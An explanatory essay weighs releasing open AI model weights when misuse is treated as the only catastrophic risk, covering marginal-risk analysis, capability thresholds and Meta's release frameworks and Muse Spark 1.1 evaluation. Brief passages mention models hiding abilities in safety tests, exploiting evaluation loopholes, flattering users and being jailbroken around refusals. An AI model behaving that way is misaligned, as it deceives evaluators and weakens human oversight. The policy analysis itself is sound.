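# Open-Weight AI Releases When Misuse Is the Only Catastrophic Risk

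## What releasing a model's weights means, and what the misuse-only assumption changes

A trained AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists mainly of a very long list of numbers. These are called weights or parameters, and they determine how the model turns a question into an answer. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. A closed model stays on computers that the developer or a partner company controls. Outsiders can use it only through a service, where the company can watch what they do and cut them off. Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 are open-weight models, while Anthropic's Claude models are closed.

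Choosing whether to release a model's weights has become harder as models have improved at biology and hacking. A published model helps a university or small company that could not afford to train its own, but it can also help someone who wants to start an epidemic or break into a hospital's computers. The developer cannot tell these users apart or take the files back.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes seven levels of access to a model. At the most closed level, a company keeps the model entirely to itself. At the next three, it offers the model through a single application, lets customers' own programs send requests to it through an application programming interface (API), or lets customers adapt it while it stays on the company's servers. At the fifth level, the company publishes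 the weights. At the last two, it also publishes the training data and code, either with or without restrictions on their use.

Those last levels are what "open source" properly means, though people often use the phrase for any model they can download. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, reserves the term for weights released with training data and code, as with the Pythia and OLMo models. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The distinction matters little for misuse, because an attacker who has the weights can run and alter the model without the training data.

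### What a developer gives up

A company that hosts a model can control its use in several ways. Users normally have accounts, which the company can tie to a verified identity, restrict or close. Separate programs screen requests and replies for signs of danger, and the model itself is trained to refuse certain requests. The company can also search its records for patterns of abuse, and can repair the model or switch it off if it turns out to be dangerous.

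Of these, only the trained refusals are part of the weights. A developer can publish its filters too, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a user who controls the model can trivially disable them. The developer also has no account to ban, no central record to search, and no way to recall the model. Casper and colleagues illustrate the loss of recall with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published that August, which has had more than three million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face.

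In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) give the standard account of what sets open-weight models apart. They list five properties and derive both the benefits and the risks of openness from them.

1. Broader access. The weights are widely available, and restrictions on who may have them are hard to enforce. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, in March 2023, as a demonstration. Having the files is still not quite the same as being able to use them, since a user also needs expertise and computing power.
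2. Greater customisability. Users can compress the model, remove parts of it or train it further. Some closed developers sell limited versions of this, on their own terms and at their own prices.
3. Local use. The model runs on the user's own hardware, so a hospital or a bank need not send confidential records to another company.
4. Irreversibility. The developer and the hosting sites can stop new downloads, but nobody can revoke the copies that exist, and their owners can pass them on.
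5. Weak monitoring. By default the developer sees nothing of how people use the model. This is a matter of degree: some customers run open-weight models through specialised hosting companies, which know what they are running and could cooperate with the developer. Someone using a private machine escapes even that.

The second property depends largely on fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A clinic might download a general-purpose model and train it on a few thousand of its own medical notes until it writes notes in the clinic's format. Training a model on examples of complying with requests it used to refuse makes it refuse less often, and training it on examples from a specialist field can make it better at that field.

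Even after a dangerous model's weights are released, some people will find it hard to use or obtain. The largest models need a lot of hardware and skill to run and fine-tune, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect the risk from the most capable ones to lie mainly with well-resourced attackers. But they add that one group's altered copy can spread to many other people, who then need not repeat the work. Bengio and colleagues describe removing a model from hosting sites as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, though motivated ones can find a copy elsewhere.

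### The misuse-only assumption

Arguments about open weights often mix two fears. One is that people will use AI to do terrible things. The other, usually called loss of control or misalignment, is that an AI system will come to pursue harmful goals that nobody gave it. The misuse-only assumption sets the second fear aside by supposing that AI can cause a catastrophe only through people who choose harmful goals. It is a thought experiment, so even someone who believes misalignment is the greater danger can adopt it to see what the case for or against a release looks like when misuse is the only catastrophic risk.

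Considerations drop out on both sides.

| | Against release | For release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removed | A deceptive model that hides its abilities in testing and goes out unnoticed; a model that copies itself from computer to computer for its own ends | Outside research on alignment, meaning how to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend; earlier public awareness of loss of control |
| Remaining | Biological attack; cyberattack | Competition; privacy; science; defence; dispersed power |

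A model with its own aims might deliberately do badly in safety tests, and its developer might then release weights it would otherwise have withheld. The misuse-only assumption rules out that motive, but it doesn't make the tests reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Testers can also underestimate a model because they did not fine-tune it as an attacker would. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger telling Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. This limitation is as much a problem for assessing bioterrorism risk as for assessing the risk of scheming models.

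The misuse-only assumption excludes the risk that a model spreads across the internet on its own initiative, but not the risk that a criminal builds a self-spreading attack program around an open-weight model, because a person chose that program's goal.

The misuse-only assumption reduces the benefits of release mainly by removing the value of alignment research for preventing an AI takeover. Some alignment research, including the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer, needs direct access to the weights. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model near the frontier. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is likely could accept a great many deaths from misuse in exchange for this research, if it made a takeover less likely. The misuse-only assumption rules out that justification. Research that makes models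 harder to misuse still counts as a benefit, but a much smaller one to weigh against an epidemic.

The assumption therefore doesn't inherently favor openness or caution. It removes a strong reason for caution, the fear that a published model might act on its own, and a strong reason for openness, the desire for outsiders to study alignment.

Two recent works come close to the misuse-only assumption without adopting it. The framework by Tse and colleagues, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, leaves loss of control out of its list of risks. It says there is no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control worse than closed release does, and that the risk would be added if such evidence appeared. This reasoning concerns only the difference openness makes, so loss of control could still be a serious danger from every kind of model.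 In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander considers takeover and misuse separately. He argues that if the large companies learned to align their own models, the threat of a takeover by an open-weight model would be limited, and human misuse would be the more troubling problem.

### What remains to be weighed

Under the misuse-only assumption, the remaining catastrophic risks are that models will help people with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Open-weight models cause other harm as well. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The assumption does not remove harms of this kind, but they are not catastrophes in the sense used here.

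The remaining benefits are more varied, and most have limits. Open weights let new firms build products without paying to train a model, which increases competition. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that competition also increases further up the supply chain, where a few companies dominate chips and computing. People who run a model locally can keep their data private and work without a connection. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis offline from a model on the phone. Scientists can repeat each other's experiments on a fixed copy of the model, whereas closed developers regularly retire models that published results depend on. But some research, such as tracing how a bias got into a model, also requires the training data.

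Defence means that people who protect computer systems can run a capable model on their own machines, adapt it and use it to look for weaknesses before attackers find them. Dispersed power is the least tangible benefit. The developer of a closed model decides what the model may do for all its users, and Kapoor and colleagues regard that as a large decision to leave to one company when people get so much of their information through such models. The misuse-only assumption doesn't weaken this benefit, since the worry is about what powerful people and firms might do.

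### Uplift and capability thresholds

Saying that a model "helps" with an attack is too vague to support a decision, so evaluators usually measure uplift, the improvement in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that comes from using the model. For a harmless example, suppose that two in ten beginners manage a soufflé with a cookbook, and five in ten manage it with a cookbook and an AI model. The uplift is thirty percentage points. A professional pastry chef, who would have succeeded anyway, gets almost none. Uplift therefore depends on who the person is and what help they already had. Zhang argues that evaluators should specify the imagined attacker before they test, including skills, money and time, because otherwise their results are hard to interpret or compare. Existing help also matters for marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what other models and tools already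 make possible.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires safeguards or forbids release. Both the threshold and the consequence of crossing it are set in advance. Zhang describes the large AI companies' safety policies as sets of these if-then commitments, and nearly all the policies have triggers for cyberattack and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a closed model crosses a lower threshold, the company may restrict it to verified users. If it crosses a higher one, the company may keep it from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos because of the model's hacking ability. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't restrict the model to verified users, so if the model crosses a threshold, the developer can either try to remove the dangerous ability before publishing or decline to publish.

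### Who is involved

Such decisions are now pressing because open-weight models are close to the frontier. Raschka (2026) estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the strongest, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model in early December 2026. Many of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI.

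Open-weight models have broad organised support in the United States. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports a joint statement of 24 July by 32 companies and industry bodies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Mozilla. The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but asked policymakers not to restrict open weights prematurely. Their arguments may still be sound even though many of them have a commercial interest in the outcome.

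The other side is harder to identify. Anthropic did not sign, and Alexander says it supports open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities, which does not settle what should happen once models have them. Some members of the Trump administration dislike the dependence on Chinese models, but Alexander found none explicitly asking for a full ban. He describes most AI safety organisations as quietly neutral. The most specific worries come from people who work on biosecurity. In *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policy staff, Kim (2026) points out that someone planning a biological attack with a downloaded model would typically leave no detectable trace, and calls for serious discussion of the conditions under which developers should publish increasingly capable models.

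## The case for releasing unless added risk is shown

Advocates of open weights generally accept that criminals can misuse a published model. They disagree with their critics about what a developer should do when nobody knows how much the model would help those criminals. Advocates think the developer should be free to publish unless those who want to stop the release show that it would add substantially to the danger people already face. This presumption would make little sense if openness had no value, so the case begins with the benefits.

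### What openness is worth

A firm that builds on a published model avoids the cost of training one. Kapoor and colleagues put that cost at around $6 million for Meta's Llama 2 models, at early-2024 prices for rented processors. The firm can also run a small, cheap model for routine work and pay for a frontier model only for hard problems. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry statement of 24 July, presents this as the way to keep AI affordable as its use grows. By 2 August, 235 companies had signed the statement, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

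According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), the cost of running open models has fallen by a factor of 6 to 50 in three years. Open models now account for about 20% of AI usage but only 4% of the revenue, so their users save a great deal, but their developers may struggle to fund the next version.

Openness also allows research that a closed developer's safety filters would block. Kapoor and colleagues cite a group that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, which most closed models would not produce. And if organisations adapt their models in different ways, one flaw is less likely to affect them all. By comparison, the Meltdown and Spectre attacks put huge numbers of computers at risk because so many relied on the same processor designs.

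Some of these benefits are smaller or less certain than they sound. The Open Source Initiative reports that about 200 models, or 0.01% of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of all downloads, so a flaw in a popular open model could still spread widely. Kapoor and colleagues say the size of the economic benefits is largely undocumented.

### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues judged the risks by adapting threat modelling, a method from computer security in which analysts work out who might attack a system, how they would do it and what stands in their way. They applied it to automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software. They did not carry out a full biological analysis, but they explained what they thought was missing from a 2023 study by Gopal and colleagues at MIT, which warned that open models could help untrained people create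 a pandemic. Their criticisms indicate what a full biological analysis would contain.

1. Threat. The analyst says what the attack is, how someone would carry it out and who that person is. A lone hacker looking for software flaws has far fewer resources than a government agency, so the two need separate treatment. Writing malicious software is a separate threat again, although researchers often lump it together with finding flaws. In the biological case, the attacker is an individual without training who tries to obtain and create a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.
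2. Existing risk. The analyst estimates how much danger there would be without open models. Hackers already have free tools for finding flaws, including fuzzers, which bombard a program with malformed input until something breaks. They also need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. For biology, the analyst would describe how far a determined amateur could get with the internet alone.
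3. Existing defences. Software companies search their own products for flaws, pay outsiders to report them and layer their protections so that one failure doesn't expose everything. Biological defences include controls on raw materials and on benchtop machines that make DNA. Few people have the skill to assemble a virus, which also limits the danger. The analyst has to judge how well these obstacles work, since a list of them proves little.
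4. Evidence of added risk. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model to automate the search for flaws. They also doubted that closed models were much safer. ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 both spotted the flaw in the same piece of real code, and a company cannot easily tell whether a user who asks about a flaw wants to repair it or exploit it. On biology, they cited early experiments by RAND and OpenAI in which people with a language model were not significantly better at finding relevant information than people with only the internet.
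5. Ease of defending against the added risk. Defenders can use AI too, for example to help fuzzers test more of a program, and they know their own systems better than an attacker does. For biology, Gopal and colleagues proposed legal liability and insurance. Kapoor and colleagues saw no evidence that these would work, especially against a well-resourced attacker.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions. The favourable view of the cyber case assumes that defenders will keep their better access to the best tools, that they will spend money on using them, and that stronger models will not upset the balance between attack and defence. In the biological case, the added risk would be higher if someone could fine-tune a model to help create a new kind of pathogen, and lower if the internet already offers an attacker similar help.

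On this basis, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated flaw-finding to be low at the time. But they found considerable marginal risk when they applied the same method to fake sexual images of real people. Open image generators can run on a phone, users can fine-tune them to depict a particular person, and several incidents had already caused harm.

### What earlier studies left out

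Kapoor and colleagues then scored seven earlier studies, one for each type of misuse, against the six steps. Only the study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material completed every step. Four of the other six offered no evidence of marginal risk.

The MIT biology study identified its threat clearly and partly addressed existing defences, but scored nothing on the other four steps. Kapoor and colleagues call it a cautionary tale because it recommended against publishing weights without comparing the models with a web search. The cyber analysis by Seger and colleagues did little better. It described malicious software in broad terms without identifying an attacker or discussing how common such attacks already were.

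A study with a low score cannot show on its own whether open models add to the risk, though its conclusion may still be correct. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this, and they add that their method is not a complete rule for deciding on a release. It provides no way to weigh benefits against risks, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

The 25 people who wrote the paper included staff of Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Open Source Initiative, all organizations with a stake in openness. One of them presented it in the Open Source Initiative's *New risk assessment framework offers clarity for open AI models* and hoped for a debate grounded "in science and today's reality, rather than hypothetical, future scenarios". That hope is reasonable for scams and fake images, which investigators can count, but less so for an AI-assisted pandemic, because all such scenarios are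 hypothetical until one happens.

### Attackers' alternatives and downstream defences

Advocates also make several arguments that do not depend on the studies' results. One is that withholding a model achieves little if attackers can get similar help elsewhere. O'Brien (2026), director of the Open Source Initiative, argues in *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever* that American restrictions would not make open models disappear and would only leave Americans less able to study and secure the models everyone else was using. Some cybersecurity officials seem to share the premise that attackers can get help elsewhere. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) infers from a June warning by the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that they no longer think anyone can confine AI's powerful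 hacking abilities to well-meaning users.

This argument works well for a model that merely matches others people can already download, but poorly for the first open model with a new dangerous ability, because attackers have nothing equivalent to download before its release.

Another argument for release is that defences against misuse work better outside the model. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model often has too little information to identify a harmful request. A persuasive email, for example, might be an advertisement or part of a scheme to steal an employee's password, depending on what the person does after the model has written it. If the model refused all such requests, it would be useless to honest people, but accepting them would help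 thieves. Mail filters, browser warnings and staff training offer better protection because they work at the points where the attack has to succeed. For biological weapons, the equivalent is to control materials and equipment and to screen orders for them.

Narayanan and Kapoor call their approach resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They contrast it with non-proliferation, which means limiting the number of people who have powerful AI, for instance through licences or a ban on open weights. Non-proliferation worked tolerably well for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, since many organisations know how to train a capable model and the cost keeps falling. A country that relied on secrecy alone would have no other defence once a model leaked or a rival trained its own.

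Narayanan and Kapoor count open releases among the measures that promote resilience but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. The misuse-only assumption strengthens this part of their case, because that drawback largely disappears if AI has no harmful goals of its own.

Resilience is harder to achieve against pathogens than against email fraud, however. A filter that misses one fraudulent message in a thousand is still very useful because each message does limited damage, but a pathogen that can cause a pandemic only has to get past defences once. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries in the company's July 2026 statement on open weights that a capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a virus with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to organise even in the best case.

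Downstream defence has also run into problems in cybersecurity, where its advocates are most confident. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* describes the early results of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations its Mythos model to secure important software. The partner companies found more than ten thousand flaws. Defenders are now held back by a shortage of people to check the reports and write fixes, and by users' slowness to install them, rather than by the difficulty of finding flaws. A hospital can therefore remain exposed for months even with access to a tool as good as the attacker's.

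### Concentrated power and unequal rules

Secrecy leaves important decisions to a few companies. In their statement, Microsoft and its fellow signatories warn that a small number of closed models would become single points of failure that attackers could breach and outsiders could not inspect. Nathan Lambert makes a similar complaint in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (Interconnects, April 2026), written just after Anthropic limited Mythos to a few partners. He thinks the world cannot keep depending on one private company to judge the security of essential infrastructure.

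This is a good argument for giving more people access, but releasing the weights is only one way to do that. A developer could give universities, hospitals and foreign governments access to a hosted model, and cut off anyone who abused it. The developer would still choose who got access, though, and advocates object to that power too.

Advocates also worry about rules that look neutral. In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a 2023 Stanford HAI policy brief, Bommasani, Kapoor and others consider a law that makes developers liable for whatever people generate with their models, including altered versions. An open developer would be liable for the work of strangers whom it could neither see nor stop. They also criticise proposals to license only models that take a lot of computing power to train, because the image generators that cause the best-documented harms take comparatively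 little.

Restrictions weigh more heavily on open developers, and O'Brien expects start-ups and small teams to suffer before the big laboratories do. But this is because open developers lack control over their released models, which also makes misuse harder to stop. A rule that burdens them more can therefore still be justified if it prevents enough harm.

### From the 2024 recommendation to stronger models

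The United States government came close to the advocates' position in 2024. The year before, President Biden had asked the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights, and its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) carried out the study. The agency received 332 public comments and adopted marginal risk as its measure. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* recommended monitoring such weights while preparing to act, rather than the other two options it considered, which were restricting them or simply accepting and promoting openness.

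NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) found too little evidence to show either that restrictions on open models were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds yet to be developed, and restrict access if the results warranted it. That evidence would include the open-closed lag, the time between a closed model reaching an ability and an open one matching it. In a passage quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), the agency called measuring marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult". It also admitted that evidence to justify a restriction might arrive only after someone had developed or released the dangerous model.

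Models have since become much better at hacking, and some advocates have shifted a little. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor still prefer resilience, but they expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and they accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. Their main objection is that restrictions cannot help for long when open models are only months behind. They also concede that governments have been slow to invest in the defences they recommend. They cite the early internet as a precedent, since society adapted to computer worms without restricting computers, but only after a period in which fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites.

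Lambert recalls that people called open weights extremely dangerous in 2019, when OpenAI withheld GPT-2, and again in 2023, when it launched GPT-4, and that the alarm passed both times. He finds the threat from an open model as capable as Mythos more tangible, and accepts that hacking ability might at some point make release "morally grey". He is reassured by the cost of running such a model, which he guesses is $10,000 a day, and by a delay of 6 to 18 months before open developers match closed laboratories. The delay may now be shorter. In December, Raschka estimated it at about three months, but he compared open models with the best closed models on public sale, and companies hold stronger ones in private.

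The Open Source Initiative and the signatories of the July statement have changed their positions less. The signatories concede some risks but argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'.

### Who should have to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor give the fullest defence of placing the burden of proof on those who would restrict releases. In *AI as Normal Technology* they argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Reasonable people can reject forecasts of AI catastrophe because there is no record of similar events from which to calculate a probability, as there is for car accidents, and forecasters' guesses can differ by orders of magnitude.

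Their 2026 essay adds that a restriction needs stronger justification when it targets harms that have not yet occurred, burdens toolmakers instead of criminals, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. Their example is the US government's attempt to control encryption software in the 1990s. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway.

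These are reasons for a government to hesitate before banning something, but they have much less force for a developer deciding what to do with its own model. A company that keeps its weights private isn't coercing anyone, and no principle of liberal democracy obliges it to publish them. For the developer, a lack of evidence favours release only if the benefits are worth an unknown risk, or if the lack of evidence itself suggests that the risk is small.

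A lack of evidence for added risk suggests that the risk is low only if the tests were likely to detect it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model would substantially help an attacker. It runs a test that would detect such help 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. If the test would have detected the help only 10% of the time, the same result lowers the chance only to about 18%. Most of the studies that Kapoor and colleagues scored resemble the weaker test, because they did not properly compare open models with the alternatives. The RAND and OpenAI experiments did compare models with the internet, but those models were much weaker than today's. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that minimal marginal risk now does not rule out risk later.

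A developer that asks for proof of a release's added risk should also ask what benefits the release adds. If attackers gain little from a new model because similar ones are already available, start-ups and scientists may gain little from it for the same reason.

It is also unclear what evidence would persuade some advocates to withhold a model. Lambert is fairly specific, saying he would consider monitoring and perhaps regulating hacking ability if open models prove to be keeping pace in it and access to Mythos does little for defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting the spread of flaw-finding tools would be counterproductive unless the balance between attack and defence changes, which implies that such a change could alter their view. Kapoor and colleagues are less clear. Even for fake sexual images, where they found considerable marginal risk, they thought it too late to contain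 the general-purpose image generators and recommended acting against specialised versions and the images themselves. That was sensible for models already in circulation, but it gives little guidance about an unreleased model.

The Microsoft statement favours protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Taken literally, this would mean waiting for an attack, which is unacceptable when the attack could cause a pandemic and the developer cannot recall the model. A more defensible version would count a controlled test as a demonstration if it showed that the model gave likely attackers much more help than they could get elsewhere.

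On that reading, the advocates' position is fairly close to that of Anthropic, which asks for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Amodei says in Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) that he has never advocated a ban. But Masnick (2026), on the blog Techdirt, argues that Anthropic's proposals would ban everything that makes open models good. The advocates and Anthropic could still agree to withhold a model if testing clearly showed added risk.

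A presumption in favour of release lets a developer that has not tested its model properly release it unless someone else proves it is dangerous. But before release the developer alone decides who can examine the model, so critics cannot gather the evidence they would need. If a model might plausibly help with a biological weapon, the developer should have to test it before releasing it.

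## Meta's position, from Llama to Muse Spark Open

Meta has published some of its models, withheld others and written rules for deciding which to publish. Its reasons have changed since the first Llama model, but its business has changed too, so it is hard to tell how much of the change in its reasons comes from worry about misuse.

### Llama and the "uniquely enable" test

Meta launched the Llama family in February 2023. According to Fortune (2026), letting outside developers download and modify the models gave Meta influence over the wider AI industry, even as rivals earned more by selling access to closed ones. Meta could afford this because it makes most of its money from advertising. In 2024, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued that "releasing Llama doesn't undercut our revenue" in the way it would for a company that sells access (*Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of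 its 'superintelligence' AI models*, 2025 news story).

Zuckerberg made that argument in his essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, where he also addressed safety. He thought governments and large institutions could keep individual criminals in check if everyone had models of about the same generation, because the institutions could run them on far more computers. That is plausible for hacking, where a defender with more computers can search more software for flaws. It is much less plausible for an epidemic, since extra computers do little to speed up a vaccine trial.

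In February 2025 Meta published its first written rules, the *Frontier AI Framework*. The main test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning a particular way someone could cause a catastrophe. Its April 2026 successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, defines a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor" in the outcome.

This test makes it hard to justify stopping a release. Suppose a small group has a 5% chance of making a weapon with textbooks and the internet, and a 40% chance with a new model. The model makes success eight times as likely, but on a strict reading it does not uniquely enable the attack, because the group might have succeeded anyway. The test also becomes less likely to block a model as other companies release similar ones, since none is then essential.

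### Caution, then a closed model

In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote in a public letter that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, would "raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He did not name an ability that would rule out release, so the letter committed Meta to very little.

Meta was also spending heavily to catch up with its rivals. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. According to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, this overhaul came after allegations that benchmark answers had contaminated Llama 4's training data.

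The new team's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, and Meta kept the weights private. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg had promised the Muse family would include new open models. The closed release still worried developers who had built projects on Llama.

### The April 2026 framework

Meta published the Advanced AI Scaling Framework alongside Muse Spark. The framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. Only the weapons and cyberattack risks matter under the assumption that misuse is the only catastrophic risk.

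For each domain, Meta lists catastrophic outcomes and the scenarios that might lead to them. In one biological scenario, a small cell of people with low or moderate skill carries out complicated laboratory work. In another, a well-resourced group of experts produces a high-impact weapon in quantity. In one cyber scenario, a model finds and exploits flaws in popular software that a team of human experts would need a month or more to find.

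Meta then assigns the model a risk level, before accounting for any safeguards. The framework's change log shows how Meta's response to each level has changed.

| Risk level | Test in April 2026 | Response in 2025 | Response in April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate or lower | The model could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Release | Deploy |
| High | Deploying the model could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Do not release | Deploy if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower |
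| Critical | Developing the model further could substantially contribute, or deploying it could uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stop | Continue development only if the risk is acceptable; deploy only if safeguards bring it down to moderate or lower |

Meta says a model substantially contributes if it is "a material factor" in the outcome. The model that raised a group's chances from 5% to 40% would easily meet this test, so Meta made it easier for a model to count as high-risk. But a high rating no longer rules out release. Release now depends on whether the safeguards are good enough, which is much harder to judge for a model that strangers can download and alter.

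Meta wrote specific rules for open-weight releases. When it tests a closed model's safeguards, it imitates attackers who can only send the model messages. For an open-weight release, it says it will also consider attackers who can train the model further. It also promises to train the model in the relevant dangerous subjects before publishing the weights, to estimate the most the model could do. This is a form of worst-case testing, which measures a model's abilities after testers have fine-tuned it for harm, as an attacker might.

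These are sensible commitments, but Meta's example of a passing mark is less reassuring. BioTIER is a set of requests for information that could support the development of biological weapons. To pass, a model must refuse or safely answer at least 80% of them, and at least 40% when testers use typical tricks to get around its refusals. A hosted service can ban someone who keeps trying, but a person with a private copy can try as often as they like. If each attempt had an independent 60% chance of success, all ten of ten attempts would fail only about once in 10,000 times. Real attempts at the same question are not independent, so this exaggerates the attacker's advantage. Meta also says it may require a higher score where the way it deploys a model increases the risk.

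The framework also uses two baselines. Meta includes an outcome only if people could not already cause it with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. In its uplift studies, however, the comparison group may use existing AI models. A model that matched its competitors could therefore pose a risk that the framework covers and still show no uplift.

The final decision rests with the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk, who reports to the chief AI officer. Meta's board and internal reviewers provide oversight, but the framework gives no outside body a veto. Wang, the chief AI officer, leads the effort to build better models and also has the authority to approve their release.

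### What Meta found in Muse Spark 1.1

In July 2026 Meta began selling outside developers API access to an updated model, Muse Spark 1.1. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives the model's risk ratings before and after safeguards. Without safeguards, the model reached the high-risk threshold for chemical and biological weapons, as the first Muse Spark had, and Meta could not rule out that it also reached the high-risk threshold for cybersecurity.

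Muse Spark 1.1's biology scores were close to those of other companies' closed models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory problems with viruses, it scored 52%, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 45%. It scored 55% on tasks involving biological design software, up from 39% for the first Muse Spark.

Its hacking results were more uneven. It solved 93% of the security puzzles in Cybench, up from 65%, but scored below 1% on two harder tests, ExploitGym and CyScenarioBench, where GPT-5.5 scored 15% and 26%. High scores on self-contained puzzles are weak evidence that a model could carry out a long attack, so Meta's uncertainty about the cyber rating seems fair. Meta was more certain about the biological rating.

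Meta concluded that, with its safeguards, the remaining risk was "moderate or lower" in both domains. It only outlined these safeguards, to avoid weakening them. They include refusing dangerous requests, acting against people who persistently try to misuse the model, and analyzing users' activity over long periods.

Some of this protection is in the model itself. According to the report's labels, Muse Spark 1.1 refused 97.7% of the BioTIER requests without the service's external guardrails.

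### Balance of power

On 10 August 2026 Zuckerberg published "The Future is for Everyone", an essay of more than 6,000 words. According to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI*, he argued for distributing advanced AI widely instead of leaving it to a small group of companies or governments. He presented a balance of power that favours individuals as the foundation of a good and safe future. On this view, giving people powerful AI is itself a safety measure, because concentrated control is one of the main dangers.

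Mark Zuckerberg said it would be "a mistake to restrict" the open-source ecosystem, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. Meta released a small open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, the same day. It also promised to release the weights of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

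The argument is strongest when the concern is abuse by the powerful. A government that wants to spy on its citizens, or a company that wants to control what they can learn, has less of an advantage if the citizens have capable AI of their own. That concern still applies if misuse is the only catastrophic risk.

The balance-of-power argument applies poorly to bioterrorism. A balance of power protects people when each side can block the other's attack or deter it by threatening to respond. A million people with good AI models cannot block a virus unless someone turns the models' advice into vaccines, ventilation and masks before the virus spreads. The threat of retaliation also does not deter an attacker whom nobody can identify or who expects to die.

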